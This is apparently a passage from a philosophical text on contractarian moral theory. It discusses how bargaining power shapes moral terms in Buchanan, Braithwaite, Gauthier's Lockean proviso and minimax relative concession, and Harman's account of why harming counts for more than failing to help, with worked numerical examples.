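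Nobody has agreed to the natural distribution, but each person can roughly predict from it what he would have without an agreement. It is also wasteful, because effort spent on guarding and stealing produces nothing. The first contract is therefore a disarmament treaty, in which each person gives up some stealing and guarding in exchange for the same from the other. In the example, this leaves A with 15 units and B with 7, and neither has to think that the other deserves what he has.

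In *Constitutional Contract*, the book's fourth chapter, Buchanan explained that disarmament alone may not be enough to secure agreement. Suppose B is bad at farming and good at theft. A rule that everyone keeps what he produces would leave B worse off than he was as a thief, so he will refuse it unless A first hands over some goods or land. The transfer could also be public services funded by a progressive income tax. The contract thus includes redistribution to secure B's cooperation, without any appeal to fairness.

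The same reasoning can work against the weak. If some people are far stronger than others, Buchanan wrote, their disarmament contract may be "something similar to the slave contract". The weak produce goods for the strong, who let them keep a little more than they could have kept in the conflict. Both sides spend less on fighting, so both gain. He admitted that this was a somewhat tortuous way to look at slavery but said he included it to make the theory fully general.

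Buchanan was not recommending slavery. In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Hartmut Kliemt says that Buchanan's deepest concern was respect for each person's autonomy, which Kliemt considers closer to Kant than to Hobbes. *Exchanges with and without the sword*, a critique of Buchanan's treatment of slavery, argues that he could have separated free exchanges from forced ones by adding a right of exit. But a master has no reason to grant that right if his slaves work only because they can't leave. So Buchanan would have had to assume the right before the bargaining began, but his theory was supposed to explain where rights come from.

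### Luke's piano and Matthew's trumpet

The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had already used a much gentler case to show how a better fallback gets someone better terms. In a 1954 lecture, published the next year, he described two bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. According to The Spectator (1955), the walls let through any sound louder than conversation, and both men have the same single hour free each day. They must decide who plays on which evenings.

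Each man most wants to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. Of the remaining two outcomes, Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, and Matthew prefers the reverse. The table shows how strong these preferences are, using payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) converted to Braithwaite's common scale.

| | Luke | Matthew |
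|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 30 | 8 |
| Only Matthew plays | 15 | 36 |
| Neither plays | 5 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 4 |

If they fail to agree, both will play, which is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's and leaves Matthew 4 points ahead. Neither can gain on the other by falling silent. If Luke did, Matthew would be 21 points ahead, and if Matthew did, he would be 22 points behind. Braithwaite took the 4-point lead as the measure of Matthew's advantage and looked for a division that preserved it without wasting any evenings. Under that division, Matthew plays on 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke on 17. On average Matthew gets about 25 points an evening and Luke about 21, so each is about 21 points better off than if both played.

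Matthew gets nine more evenings mainly because the noise bothers him less. If the landlord locked up both instruments whenever the two men failed to agree, their fallback would be silence, which puts Luke 5 points ahead. The same calculation would then give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, with no change in either man's tastes.

The result also depends on the common scale. Braithwaite set this scale by assuming that two particular changes of strategy were worth the same to both men. Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but noted that Braithwaite defended this assumption almost entirely with geometry, which Suppes doubted would persuade the two men. The Nash solution needs no common scale, but it gives Luke far fewer evenings. Matthew gets 13 out of every 14, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes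 to Game Theory and Ethics*. Luke enjoys Matthew's playing half as much as his own, so he loses relatively little by giving up an evening. Like the other two, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution favors Matthew, giving him 7 evenings out of 11.

### Rawls's objection

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls thought that Braithwaite's analysis had clearly gone wrong, and he changed the instruments in the example to show this. If Matthew is a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who needs quiet, then on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls concluded that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice at all, because people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, and under this principle they would still settle them that way. In his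 view, Braithwaite lacked a morally acceptable starting point, and no theory of bargaining can supply one.

Rawls later extended the objection from individual threats to the advantages that accumulate over a society's history. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage in which Rawls applies it to political power, wealth and native endowments. By that standard, Buchanan's contract is unfair even if nobody makes an explicit threat. Barry (1979), in *Don't Shoot The Trumpeter*, argued instead that Braithwaite and his rivals had tried to divide utility when they should have divided opportunity. Dividing opportunity need not give a man extra evenings for tolerating noise.

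Hobbes or an error theorist would ask where Rawls gets a moral standard for judging starting points before anyone has agreed on a morality. Still, most people who want a morality want it partly as protection against the strong, and terms based on threat advantage give the least protection to those who need it most. That is a reason to look for different terms, provided they would last.

### Do terms have to follow power?

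Defenders of Hobbes and Buchanan can reply that equal terms would last only until a strong person decided to use his power. If he can do better by fighting, he has no reason to accept such terms, and an error theorist can't tell him that he is obliged to accept them anyway. On this view, only terms that reflect real power give everybody a reason to comply.

Buchanan developed this defense in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. People who inherit a set of rules never agreed to them, so he supposed they compare what they have with what they could expect from a new negotiation. If the rules give them much less, more of them will break the law. He imagined violations rising from 0.001 percent of all behavior to 0.01 percent within a generation. The community must then either pay for more enforcement or change the rules.

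In his example of the second option, A and B settle on 15 units for A and 7 for B. Later, A comes to believe that they are now equally strong and that a fight would leave each with 6. A may then offer to move to 13 and 9, because B now seems dangerous. Buchanan suspected that some heirs to great fortunes who campaign for social justice are making a similar calculation, perhaps without realizing it.

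The example doesn't show that terms have to follow power closely. B still gains from the old agreement, which gives him 7 units when a fight would give him 6. The danger is that B would now lose only 1 unit if the agreement broke down, while A would lose 9, so B can threaten a breakdown more credibly. An even split of 11 each would have left both men better off than fighting, before and after the change, though A would have gained only 1 unit from it at first and might have pushed for more. If A could have got 12 by fighting, he would have rejected an even split, and the defense would succeed. Power therefore rules out some terms, but it can leave a wide range, and terms near the middle of that range may outlast those that match the current balance exactly.

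Renegotiating whenever power shifts can also restart the fighting that the contract was supposed to prevent. Nobody can observe the natural distribution once people have stopped fighting, so if A thinks he would still win and B thinks they are now equal, they may have no convincing way to find out except to fight.

The prospect of a new negotiation also gives both men a reason to arm. Suppose they always split the gains from peace equally, as they did at first. Each unit that A adds to his own fallback, or takes off B's, then raises A's share by half a unit. The same is true for B, so if weapons are cheap enough, both will buy them. When their purchases cancel out, the shares stay where they were and both men are poorer. Terms that depend on each man's power therefore bring back some of the waste that disarmament removed.

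A different bargaining solution would not prevent this. *Game Theory and Ethics* suggests that a contract based on the Nash or the proportional solution might hold up better with new members or new technology, because reapplying the solution within a smaller group leaves everyone's share unchanged. But under both solutions, the shares change when someone's fallback changes.

Hobbes avoided these costs by forbidding renegotiation, which leaves subjects with no remedy against a bad sovereign. Buchanan objected that people under such a sovereign have no real rights. He wanted the state to enforce the rules without writing them, like a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. He conceded that there is no obvious way to control the referee. He also held that basic rights should change only by agreement, starting from whatever rights people have now, so that the rules stay predictable.

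This gives a veto to those who benefit most from the existing terms. Slaves can't end a slave contract without their masters' consent, so they have to buy that consent or become dangerous enough to get it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Buchanan expected favored groups to give way when their position became unsafe. But he admitted that a group in control of the government may feel secure enough to refuse, and that disorder or revolution may follow.

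A slave contract shows that an agreement gains little security by reflecting the parties' power. The slave complies only while the threat lasts, so the master has to keep paying for guards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that, for someone who agrees under threat of violence, the contract hardly differs from the state of nature. Gauthier used this to argue that self-interested people would want the starting point of the bargain to exclude gains from coercion.

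## Gauthier: agreement from a starting point free of exploitation

Gauthier wanted to derive impartial rules from self-interest alone. His parties, like Buchanan's, know their own talents and possessions, want as much as possible for themselves, and don't care how the others fare. But in *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected Buchanan's starting point for the bargain, which is the outcome of a conflict without rules. He also rejected the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what the parties would get if they carried out their threats. In his view, people may bring to the bargain only what they have acquired without taking advantage of one another.

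### Where self-interest needs no rules

Gauthier began with the perfectly competitive market of economic theory, in which people would need no morality. Chiotis (2012) sets out its four conditions in *Morals by Convention*. Every good has a single owner, who may use or trade it freely. Only the person who consumes a good benefits from it, and nobody cares about anyone else's gains. Trades have no externalities, meaning effects on people who took no part in them. Everyone knows the prices and what the economy can produce.

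Under these conditions, economists can show that when all the traders do the best they can for themselves, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could gain more without someone else losing. In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest leads both parties to an outcome that is worse for each of them. But a perfect market has no such problem for moral rules to correct, so Gauthier called it a "morally free zone". He did not think that everyday life was much like this. The ideal case shows what moral rules are for, because people need them where markets fail.

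*Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) illustrates such a failure with factories that release their waste into the air. Suppose each of ten factories saves 5 units by polluting instead of cleaning up, and its smoke does 1 unit of damage to every factory, including itself. Polluting leaves a factory 4 units better off whatever the others do, so each one pollutes. But when all ten pollute, each saves 5 units and suffers 10 in damage.

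The factories could agree to stop polluting, but they would have to settle the terms. If a factory suffers little from smoke because it is upwind of the rest, or finds cleaning unusually expensive, it will lose by the agreement unless the others pay it. Many different payments would leave everyone better off, and Gauthier treated the choice of terms as a bargaining problem. Each factory would still gain by polluting in secret. Gauthier's answer was the constrained maximizer, an agent that keeps fair agreements with others it expects to keep them, even when it could gain by cheating.

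### Minimax relative concession

Gauthier's bargainers begin by claiming as much as they could get without driving the others away. Their claims are incompatible, so they have to make concessions. He measured each party's concession as a fraction of the most it could have gained:

relative concession = (best possible gain − actual gain) / best possible gain

Gauthier measures each party's relative concession as a fraction, which is 0 if the party gets everything it claimed and 1 if it gets no more than its fallback. These fractions can be compared without a common scale of utility. Under his rule, minimax relative concession, the parties choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

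In the earlier case, a poor party and a rich party divide 100 units of money, and both have fallbacks of zero. The poor party could gain at most 50, and the rich party at most 100. The table shows what each concedes under three divisions.

| Poor party's share | Poor party's concession | Rich party's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 units (Nash) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 38 units (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
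| 61 units (egalitarian) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

No division brings the larger concession below 0.38. If the poor party gets fewer than 38 units, its concession rises above 0.38, and if it gets more, the rich party's concession does. Gauthier's rule therefore gives the same result here as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

Gauthier argued that rational people would accept this rule even if they cared nothing for fairness. There will be no agreement unless somebody concedes at least 0.38. A rational policy is the same for everyone, so if conceding that much were irrational for one party, it would be irrational for all, and rational people could never agree. Nobody needs to concede more than 0.38, so conceding more would be irrational. He added that the result is fair, because nobody has to accept a smaller fraction of the possible gain so that somebody else can have a larger one.

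The argument assumes that two concessions are equal when they are the same fraction of each party's best gain. A supporter of the Nash solution can measure them differently. Moving from 38 units to 33 reduces the poor party's gain by about 7 percent and increases the rich party's by about 8 percent, so the rich party can say that the poor one has less reason to hold out. Both measures apply to the two parties in the same way, and equal rationality doesn't determine which to use. Gauthier himself had switched to the Nash solution by 1993.

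### Purple People and Green People

Any such rule takes the fallbacks as given, and Gauthier used a story about two islands to show how much that matters. The Purple People have managed their resources well, while the Green People have squandered theirs and are close to collapse. Purple explorers find the Greens, who have no ships, and the Purples debate what to do.

Some of the Purples, the Utilitarians, want to give up their comfortable lives to rescue the Greens. Others want to trade with the Greens on terms that benefit both peoples, starting from what each has now. A third group wants to stay away because it expects such an unequal relationship to cause too much strain. The Hobbists want to kill the Greens and take their resources. They point out that the Greens can't fight back, so the Purples would do this without an agreement and have nothing to gain by making one.

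Gauthier thought that killing the Greens would be wrong even if the Purples felt no sympathy for them, but he admitted that minimax concession gave him no argument against killing them. He needed a limit on the bargain's starting point to rule it out, and in 1979 he saw no way to derive one from mutual advantage. He called the conflict between his theory and his moral conviction a kind of schizophrenia. By 1986, he believed he could justify the limit.

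### The Lockean proviso

John Locke held that someone may take land out of common use if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, interpreted this as a ban on taking things when that makes others worse off. Gauthier extended the ban to every kind of interaction. His Lockean proviso says that people may not bring to the bargain anything they gained by making others worse off, unless they had to do so to avoid being made worse off themselves.

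Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, explains that Gauthier judged whether someone was made worse off by comparing her situation with what she could have expected if the other party had been absent. If I push a swimmer under, she is worse off than if I had not been there. If she gets into trouble by herself and I walk past, I have failed to help her, but I have not violated the proviso, because she is no worse off than she would have been without me.

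Gauthier used the same comparison to work out what people own when they start to bargain. Without other people, I could still use my own strength and skill but not theirs. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to his own body and abilities, and a master who forces someone to work violates that right.

People also have a right to compensation when others use what they have produced. Suppose I take cabbages that you grew and valued at 10, but that are worth 30 to me. The proviso requires me to give you something you value at 10, so that you lose nothing. A market price might also have given you half of my remaining gain of 20, but you are entitled to that price only under full property rights, which Gauthier introduced as a further step. He argued that people may take land and goods out of common use if everyone else remains at least as well off, and that this is possible because owners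 with secure property can specialize and trade.

The proviso therefore allows great inequality. In the earlier example, a fallback of 40 for the rich party cut the poor party's share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from 38 units to 23. Gauthier would exclude that fallback, restoring the poor party's 38, if the rich party could get the 40 only by robbing people who are to join the agreement. He would count it if the 40 came from savings or a rare talent, and the poor party would get 23.

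### The masters who freed their slaves

Gauthier uses a story about masters and slaves to explain why he thinks self-interested people would accept the proviso. One of the masters observes that coercion is wasteful, since the masters pay for guards and whips and the slaves suffer from them. If the slaves agreed to serve without coercion, both groups would gain. The masters free the slaves on these terms, expecting them to keep serving, but the freed slaves soon stop.

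For example, suppose slavery gives the masters 10 and the slaves 2, and ending the coercion would add 6 to the total. Minimax relative concession splits the 6 evenly, so the masters get 13 and the slaves 5. Both do better than before, but the slaves accepted 5 only because the guards would otherwise have kept them at 2. Once the guards have gone, the slaves can earn 7 by working for themselves, so they leave.

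Suppose the masters would also get 7 on their own. If the two groups start from 7 each and can still produce 18 together, the same rule gives each group 9. Neither would do better by leaving, so both have much less reason to abandon this agreement. Gauthier concluded that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable.

However, the masters in the story made the mistake of giving up their power to coerce. If they had freed the slaves but kept their weapons, the former slaves would have compared 5 with 2 and might have gone on serving. With good weapons, the masters might have needed very little effort to keep the threat credible. Gauthier knew that such arrangements can survive. He wrote that they depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology, and that these undermine the equal rationality that an impartial morality requires. This is plausible for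 ideology, since a slave who believes he was born to serve is mistaken, but less so for technology, since a slave who obeys because his master has a gun may be reasoning perfectly well.

Even a stable agreement may violate the proviso. Suppose the masters' grandchildren still own all the good land. The slaves' grandchildren will stay for 5 if they would earn only 3 by leaving, even though the landowners' advantage comes from slavery. The proviso excludes that advantage because of how the families acquired it, but stability depends only on what people could do now. The story therefore gives self-interested people a reason not to rely on threats they can't maintain, but much less reason to undo the effects of past force.

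### Moral premise or rational requirement?

Lehning objects that Gauthier's parties never bargain over the proviso. They arrive with what Lehning calls a knapsack of talents and rights, and bargain only over what they can add to it by cooperating. Gauthier accepted this description, writing, "Rights provide the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement." Lehning concludes that a moral assumption shapes everything that follows. He argues that the theory would be stronger if the parties agreed first on their rights and then on how to divide the gains.

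Gauthier also let only some differences between people affect the outcome. Natural talents count, but he assumed that each person has an ideally rational representative at the bargaining table, so nobody gains by being a better negotiator. Lehning finds this ad hoc, since negotiating is a talent too. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) makes a similar complaint in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*. Gauthier assumed that all the bargainers want to leave the state of nature and will make concessions to do so, which in her view amounts to giving them equal bargaining power. She concludes that his moral standards are an input to the theory, not its result.

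An error theorist can't accept the proviso as a moral truth that comes before any agreement. To do without that assumption, the theorist could either show that rational people would refuse to cooperate on any other basis or make the proviso part of what they agree on.

Gauthier took the first way. He argued that a rational person would be narrowly compliant, that is, willing to keep agreements only if they are fair and start from a fair position. Someone who is broadly compliant will keep any agreement that leaves her better off than no agreement, and so invites others to exploit her. Koons (1994) sets out the argument and an objection to it by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. If everyone is narrowly compliant, nobody can gain by offering unfair terms, and nobody has a reason to become less strict. But Kraus and Coleman point out that whether becoming narrowly compliant benefits a person depends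 on how she expects others to act, and they conclude that becoming narrowly compliant is almost never rational.

Suppose an employer offers a worker 5 for a job when a fair wage would be 9, and she can get only 2 elsewhere because of past coercion. If she refuses, she loses 3. Her refusal will raise the wage only if the employer can't easily replace her, or if enough other workers refuse as well. A union might make refusal worthwhile for all of them, but a lone worker can't be sure that others will join her. So universal narrow compliance would sustain itself once it existed, but people who now live on unfair terms may have no reason to be the first to refuse them.

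Jan Narveson, who developed Gauthier's approach into a defense of libertarianism, took the second way and treated the proviso as what people agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people accept morality first of all because they are vulnerable to attack by others. Each person therefore has a reason to give up making others worse off if the others do the same.

This removes the unexplained premise and suits an error theorist much better, but it leaves the proviso dependent on power. People who fear one another will readily agree to it. A strong party with less to fear may demand payment, as the thief did in Buchanan's example, and the Purples have no reason to offer the Greens such an agreement. Lehning's proposal to bargain over rights first has the same problem, because the parties to that earlier bargain also need a fallback.

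Gauthier's claim that the proviso is purely a requirement of rationality therefore seems too strong. People of roughly equal power have good prudential reasons to adopt it. Where power is very unequal, the weak would like everyone to adopt it, but the strong may have no reason to agree.

### How much the proviso protects

Critics have also asked whether you can take advantage of people without making them worse off. Lehning applies an argument that G. A. Cohen made against Nozick. Suppose you and I each get 10 from land that we use in common. I fence it all in, farm it more efficiently and hire you for 11. You are better off than when the land was common, so I have satisfied the proviso. But if we had split the land equally, you might have got 20, and if you had fenced it first, I might now be working for you.

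Gauthier replied that people do not take advantage of others simply by seizing an opportunity first, any more than the winner of a race takes advantage of the other runners. He accepted that if all goods were in fixed supply, nobody could take more than an equal share. Lehning points out that the supply of land is more or less fixed, and concludes that Gauthier should have accepted equal shares of it. Gauthier could answer that private owners get more out of the land, so the supply of goods can grow even if the supply of land cannot. But this argument does not justify unequal shares, because two equal farms would also be privately owned.

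It can be hard to tell how someone would have fared without the other party. Lehning reports that Rawls thought what people would have outside society was either unknowable or irrelevant, since everyone is born into an existing society. Gauthier's test works best for simple cases such as theft and forced labor, where we can tell what the victim would have kept. A surgeon's skill would earn her nothing if she lived alone, and it is much less clear what she and a hospital cleaner would each have had without the millions of people whose work makes modern medicine possible.

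### The dispute over symmetry

Gauthier and Nash both assumed symmetry, meaning that two people in identical situations would gain equally. Most of the impartiality in their theories comes from this assumption. John Thrasher, in a 2014 criticism cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint and does not follow from the parties' rationality. If he is right, contractarians who claim to assume only that the parties are rational are not entitled to assume symmetry as well.

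A simple game shows the difficulty. Two people in identical situations each write down how much of 100 units they demand. They get what they asked for if the demands total 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. If she expects him to demand 70 and he expects her to demand 30, her best demand is 30 and his is 70. Neither has made a mistake, and neither can gain by changing only their own demand. The same is true of every other division of the 100 units, so rational people may split them evenly but don't have to.

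Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that contractarians can derive symmetry without any moral assumption, because they are asking what people would agree on if only their interests and rationality affected the result. A custom, or a rule about who speaks first, may lead two identical people to an unequal split, but without such influences nothing favors one person over the other.

This is a good answer for hypothetical bargains. Actual people have customs and do not all speak at once, so they may reasonably ask why the hypothetical result should guide them. Symmetry would also determine less than Gauthier needed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy it but give the poor party different shares. Symmetry allows this because the poor and rich parties are not in identical situations. It also does not determine whether a party may count stolen goods as part of its fallback.

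### Gauthier's revision

Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 and had by then given up several of its main claims, though he still believed a contractarian moral theory was possible. He published a revised version of his theory in 2013 in "Twenty-Five On", an article marking the book's anniversary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gauthier no longer treated the choice of moral rules as a bargaining problem, or the parties as people who each try to get the most for themselves. He now described them as Pareto-optimizers, who look for an outcome that leaves no benefits unused. They still act for their own benefit, with no added concern for others, but Gauthier had changed his view of how it is rational to pursue that benefit.

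To choose among optimal outcomes, he proposed a principle called maximin proportionate gain. It measures each person's gain from cooperation as a proportion of the most that person could have gained, and selects the outcome in which the smallest of these proportions is as large as possible. In the case of the poor and rich parties, the poor party gets 38 units, and each party gets 62 percent of its best possible gain. Minimax relative concession gives the same result, because a party that concedes 38 percent of its best gain keeps the other 62 percent. Gauthier had already pointed out in 1979 that the two ways of stating the rule are equivalent.

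The revision kept the original rule but changed the argument for it. Gauthier now had to show that rational people are Pareto-optimizers and would divide the gains by this rule. He no longer had to show that hard bargainers would settle on that division, the claim that supporters of the Nash solution and critics of symmetry had attacked.

Optimality alone does not determine how the gains from cooperation are divided. In the earlier example of two farmers, every outcome is optimal except the one in which both steal. That includes the outcome in which one farmer robs an honest neighbor, because nobody could do better without the thief doing worse. Maximin proportionate gain rules this outcome out, because the victim gets 0, less than the 1 he would have got without any cooperation.

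A farmer who wants only to do well for himself can still ask why it would be irrational to prefer the 5 he gets by stealing to the 3 he gets by cooperating. In 1986, Gauthier tried to answer him by arguing that people who are rational in the ordinary sense, seeking the most for themselves, would choose to become constrained maximizers. In 2013, Gauthier proposed a different conception of rationality. An error theorist can adopt this conception as a policy if it serves her aims, but the farmer makes no obvious mistake if he rejects it.

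## Harman: why harming counts for more than failing to help

Gauthier's contract is hypothetical, so actual people can ask why it should guide them. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that people have already made an agreement and that their moral opinions reflect its terms. Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help, and Harman explained this as a compromise between people with unequal power.

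### Agreement without words

For Harman, a group has an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. A settled habit counts as an intention. Members need not have consented on a particular day, and the agreement lasts only as long as they keep these intentions. Someone who intends to do her part is already motivated to do it, so Harman thought there was nothing more to explain about why people keep such agreements. A person who only pretends to agree has not agreed, and Harman conceded that such a person may have no reason to stop pretending.

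Harman (1983), in *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, described morality as conventions that result from "continual tacit bargaining and adjustment". His model was Hume's pair of rowers, who keep adjusting to each other until they row at the same rate, usually somewhere between the rates they would prefer. Suppose one likes 20 strokes a minute and the other 30. If they are equally keen to get across, they may settle on 25. If only the slower rower is in a hurry, he has more to lose from a boat that turns in circles, so he will probably adjust more, and they may settle on 28. The rate they settle on reflects their bargaining power, even though they never discuss it.

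Harman was a relativist rather than an error theorist. He held that whether it is wrong of someone to do something depends on an agreement, much as whether a dog is large depends on which dogs we compare it with. Such judgments can therefore be true relative to an agreement. But Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, allowed that many people may use moral words as if the same demands applied to everyone. He compared them to physicists before Einstein, who assumed that an object's mass was the same for every observer. Physicists dropped the assumption but kept the word "mass", and Harman recommended doing the same with "wrong". An error theorist who wants to rebuild morality can follow that advice.

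### A compromise between strong and weak

A surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a sixth and giving them his organs. Most people think she must not do this, although they also think she should try to help as many patients as she can. Harman found this hard to explain if moral feelings come from sympathy, since there are five people to sympathize with on one side and only one on the other.

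Harman suggested that people with different amounts of wealth and strength had reached a compromise. Rich and poor, strong and weak would all benefit if everyone tried not to harm anyone else, so all of them can accept a strict rule against harming others. But the rich and strong would resist a duty to do everything possible for people in need, because they would have to provide most of the help and would seldom need any themselves. The poor and weak would probably have to settle for a less demanding duty.

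The table gives some illustrative payoffs, with each group's fallback set at zero.

| Terms | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Ban on harm | +3 | +5 |
| Ban on harm and cheap aid | +2 | +7 |
| Ban on harm and a full duty of aid | −1 | +13 |

The strong and the weak both gain from a ban on harming others. A full duty of aid would leave the strong worse off than having no agreement, so they refuse it. But both groups gain from a duty to give aid that takes little effort, such as calling an ambulance for a stranger. The likely result is a firm duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

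Harman stressed that this explanation requires bargaining. If people had merely come to share a belief about the facts, their unequal power would not have affected what they believed. He also thought an agreement could explain any part of morality that utilitarians can, because people may consider the general benefit when they adjust their terms. He thought utilitarians had no equally good explanation of why the surgeon must let five people die.

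### Would the strong agree to help at all?

The philosopher Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), objected that self-interested rich people would reject even a weak duty of charity. In the table, the strong get 3 from the ban alone and only 2 if they must also provide aid that burdens them little. But they need the weak to respect the ban, and if the weak refuse to do so unless they get some help in return, the strong get nothing.

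How much help the weak can obtain depends on how the bargaining goes. Suppose the groups can agree on any amount of aid, and each unit the strong give up is always worth 2 to the weak, as in the table. If the strong give up *a*, they gain 3 − *a* and the weak gain 5 + 2*a*. The Nash product, (3 − *a*)(5 + 2*a*), is largest when *a* is 0.25, a quarter of the cheap aid. Gauthier's minimax relative concession makes *a* about 1.06, slightly more than the cheap aid. Both are far below the 4 that the strong would give up under a full duty, as Harman would predict, but Gauthier's solution requires about four times as much help as Nash's.

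Lomasky also reports a counterexample that Christopher New published in 1977. In it, one person is strong but poor, and another is weak but rich. The rich person would welcome a ban on harm, but the poor person has no reason to accept one, because he has little to fear from the rich person and could profit by robbing him. Harman answered, in a remark Lomasky quotes, that "the rich can afford armies." Lomasky (1980) replied in *Relativism and Rights* that the poor are usually the largest group in a society and that numbers are also a source of strength.

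If the poor are that strong, Harman was wrong to assume that the ban alone benefits everyone. But their strength would also help explain why there is any duty to help. A rich person who can't keep the poor away by force has a reason to offer them something to leave him alone, as Buchanan expected a productive person to pay off a skilled thief. So Lomasky can't easily press both objections at once, because the rich can refuse all charity only if they don't need the cooperation of the poor.

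Harman has more trouble explaining the surgeon case. Lomasky notes that rich and poor are about equally likely to need a new organ, so differences in wealth give them little to disagree about. Suppose six people know that five of them will need organs and one will stay healthy, but not which one. Each has a one in six chance of surviving if surgeons may not kill for organs, and a five in six chance if they may. Self-interested bargainers would therefore seem to want to let surgeons kill for organs, which most people find monstrous.

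Harman could reply that real people know something about their own health, and that the young and fit would resist this rule for the same reason the rich resist charity. He also argued, following Hobbes, that nobody can sincerely agree to give up self-defense, because people know they would break such an agreement if attacked. That explains why the healthy patient may fight back, but not why the surgeon shouldn't operate on him once he is unconscious. Unequal power explains the limits of charity better than it explains the surgeon case, which Harman started from.

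### Did anyone bargain?

Harman thought people could be party to a moral agreement even if they don't remember making it and can't list its terms. He argued that the agreement requires only that they have the right intentions now, not that they once took part in a ceremony. He also said that the members of an orchestra or a team of acrobats have understandings that they can't fully state, although they notice at once when someone violates them.

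Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva raised a different difficulty in their book *Relativism*. They argued that people can invent the rules of football from nothing, but can't negotiate about morality unless they already understand words such as "good" and "evil" and know how to apply them. Boghossian replied in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention* (2022) that a group can set up a rule without words, by punishing those who break it, teaching children to follow it and encouraging resentment toward offenders. People must have established the conventions of language in a similar way, since they could not have used language to do so. Boghossian added that even if negotiators needed the concept of wrongness, they would only have to know that calling an act wrong is a way of condemning it, and they could still disagree completely about which acts to condemn.

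This shows that people could have reached a moral agreement without discussing it, but not that bargaining produced the one we have. By Harman's definition, people who follow a rule only because their parents taught it to them still have an agreement, as long as each expects the others to follow it too. His explanation of why harming counts for more also requires that the strong held out for a weaker duty to help. If they did, the duty should be stronger in places where the rich depend more on the poor. Psychologists have begun to test in experiments whether moral judgments vary with bargaining power in this way.

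### Rival explanations

The difference between harming and not helping might instead come from how people think about actions. Psychologists have found that people often judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency they call omission bias. If the bias is just as strong among people of equal power, Harman's explanation is at best incomplete. In 1976, Robert Coburn suggested that natural selection may favor a disposition to avoid harming others and to help them only a little. Lomasky, who reports this suggestion, notes that Coburn offered no direct evidence for it. He also doubts that it competes with Harman's view, because genes might promote these rules by leading people to bargain.

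Lomasky's own explanation is that a strong duty to help would demand too much. A person can harm others in only a limited number of ways, so she can plan her life to avoid them. But others can need her help in any number of ways, depending on what they want and what happens to them. Lomasky measures the strength of a duty to help by the ratio of the recipient's benefit to the helper's loss at which helping becomes compulsory. If the ratio is 1.1, she has to give up an evening she values at 10 whenever someone else would get 11 from it, and there is nearly always such a person. If it is 100, she has to help only in something like an emergency.

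Lomasky based this argument on natural rights of the kind Locke described, which protect each person's freedom to lead her own life. Harman (1980) responded in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* that relativism is their only plausible foundation. Lomasky answered that people have natural rights simply because they are human, so rights that depend on a bargain can't be natural.

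An error theorist has to side with Harman about where rights come from, but can still use Lomasky's point about interruptions. Almost anyone with plans, rich or poor, would want some protection from constant demands for help. People of equal power might therefore agree on a firm duty not to harm and a limited duty to help, and inequality would widen the gap between the two. If so, much of the gap should remain as people become more equal, whereas Harman's explanation implies that it should mostly close. The argument assumes that people can fairly easily avoid harming others. That is true of murder and robbery, but less true of the small harms people do to strangers by driving or by buying goods made in dangerous factories.

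### Does the explanation justify the rule?

Suppose Harman is right that the poor accepted a weak duty to help because they could get nothing better from a grossly unequal position. Lomasky argued that people who learn this will be less confident that harming is worse than failing to help, because they will have discovered that nothing about harming itself makes it worse and that the rich refused to give more. He found it odd that, if morality rests on a convention, people should become less committed to it when they see the convention clearly.

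Harman had said in 1975 that he was explaining this part of morality, not endorsing it. He answered Lomasky, "But that would be to assume that moral relativism is false." Lomasky agreed that it would, and accused him of arguing in a circle. Harman had defended relativism as the best explanation of people's moral intuitions, and was now dismissing an intuition because it conflicted with relativism.

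An error theorist can accept Lomasky's observation and explain it. If people ordinarily take moral rules to be objective, as Mackie thought, they will naturally lose some confidence in a rule when they learn that it came from a bargain. They give up a false belief about the rule, but they may still benefit from keeping the rule. *What are we arguing about?* (2005), a set of lecture notes from MIT, suggests two ways they could defend it. The rich may prefer to say that an unequal deal is fair if both sides accept it, as with a loan on terms set by the bank. The poor may prefer to say that an unfair deal is still a deal, and that people make the best deal they can.

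The second answer suits an error theorist better, because it does not depend on a standard of fairness that existed before the bargain. But it gives the poor a reason to keep the rule only until they can get a better one. Lomasky was therefore right that learning about the bargain can weaken people's commitment to its terms, and those who benefit least from the terms have the most reason to reconsider.

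### Criticizing the terms

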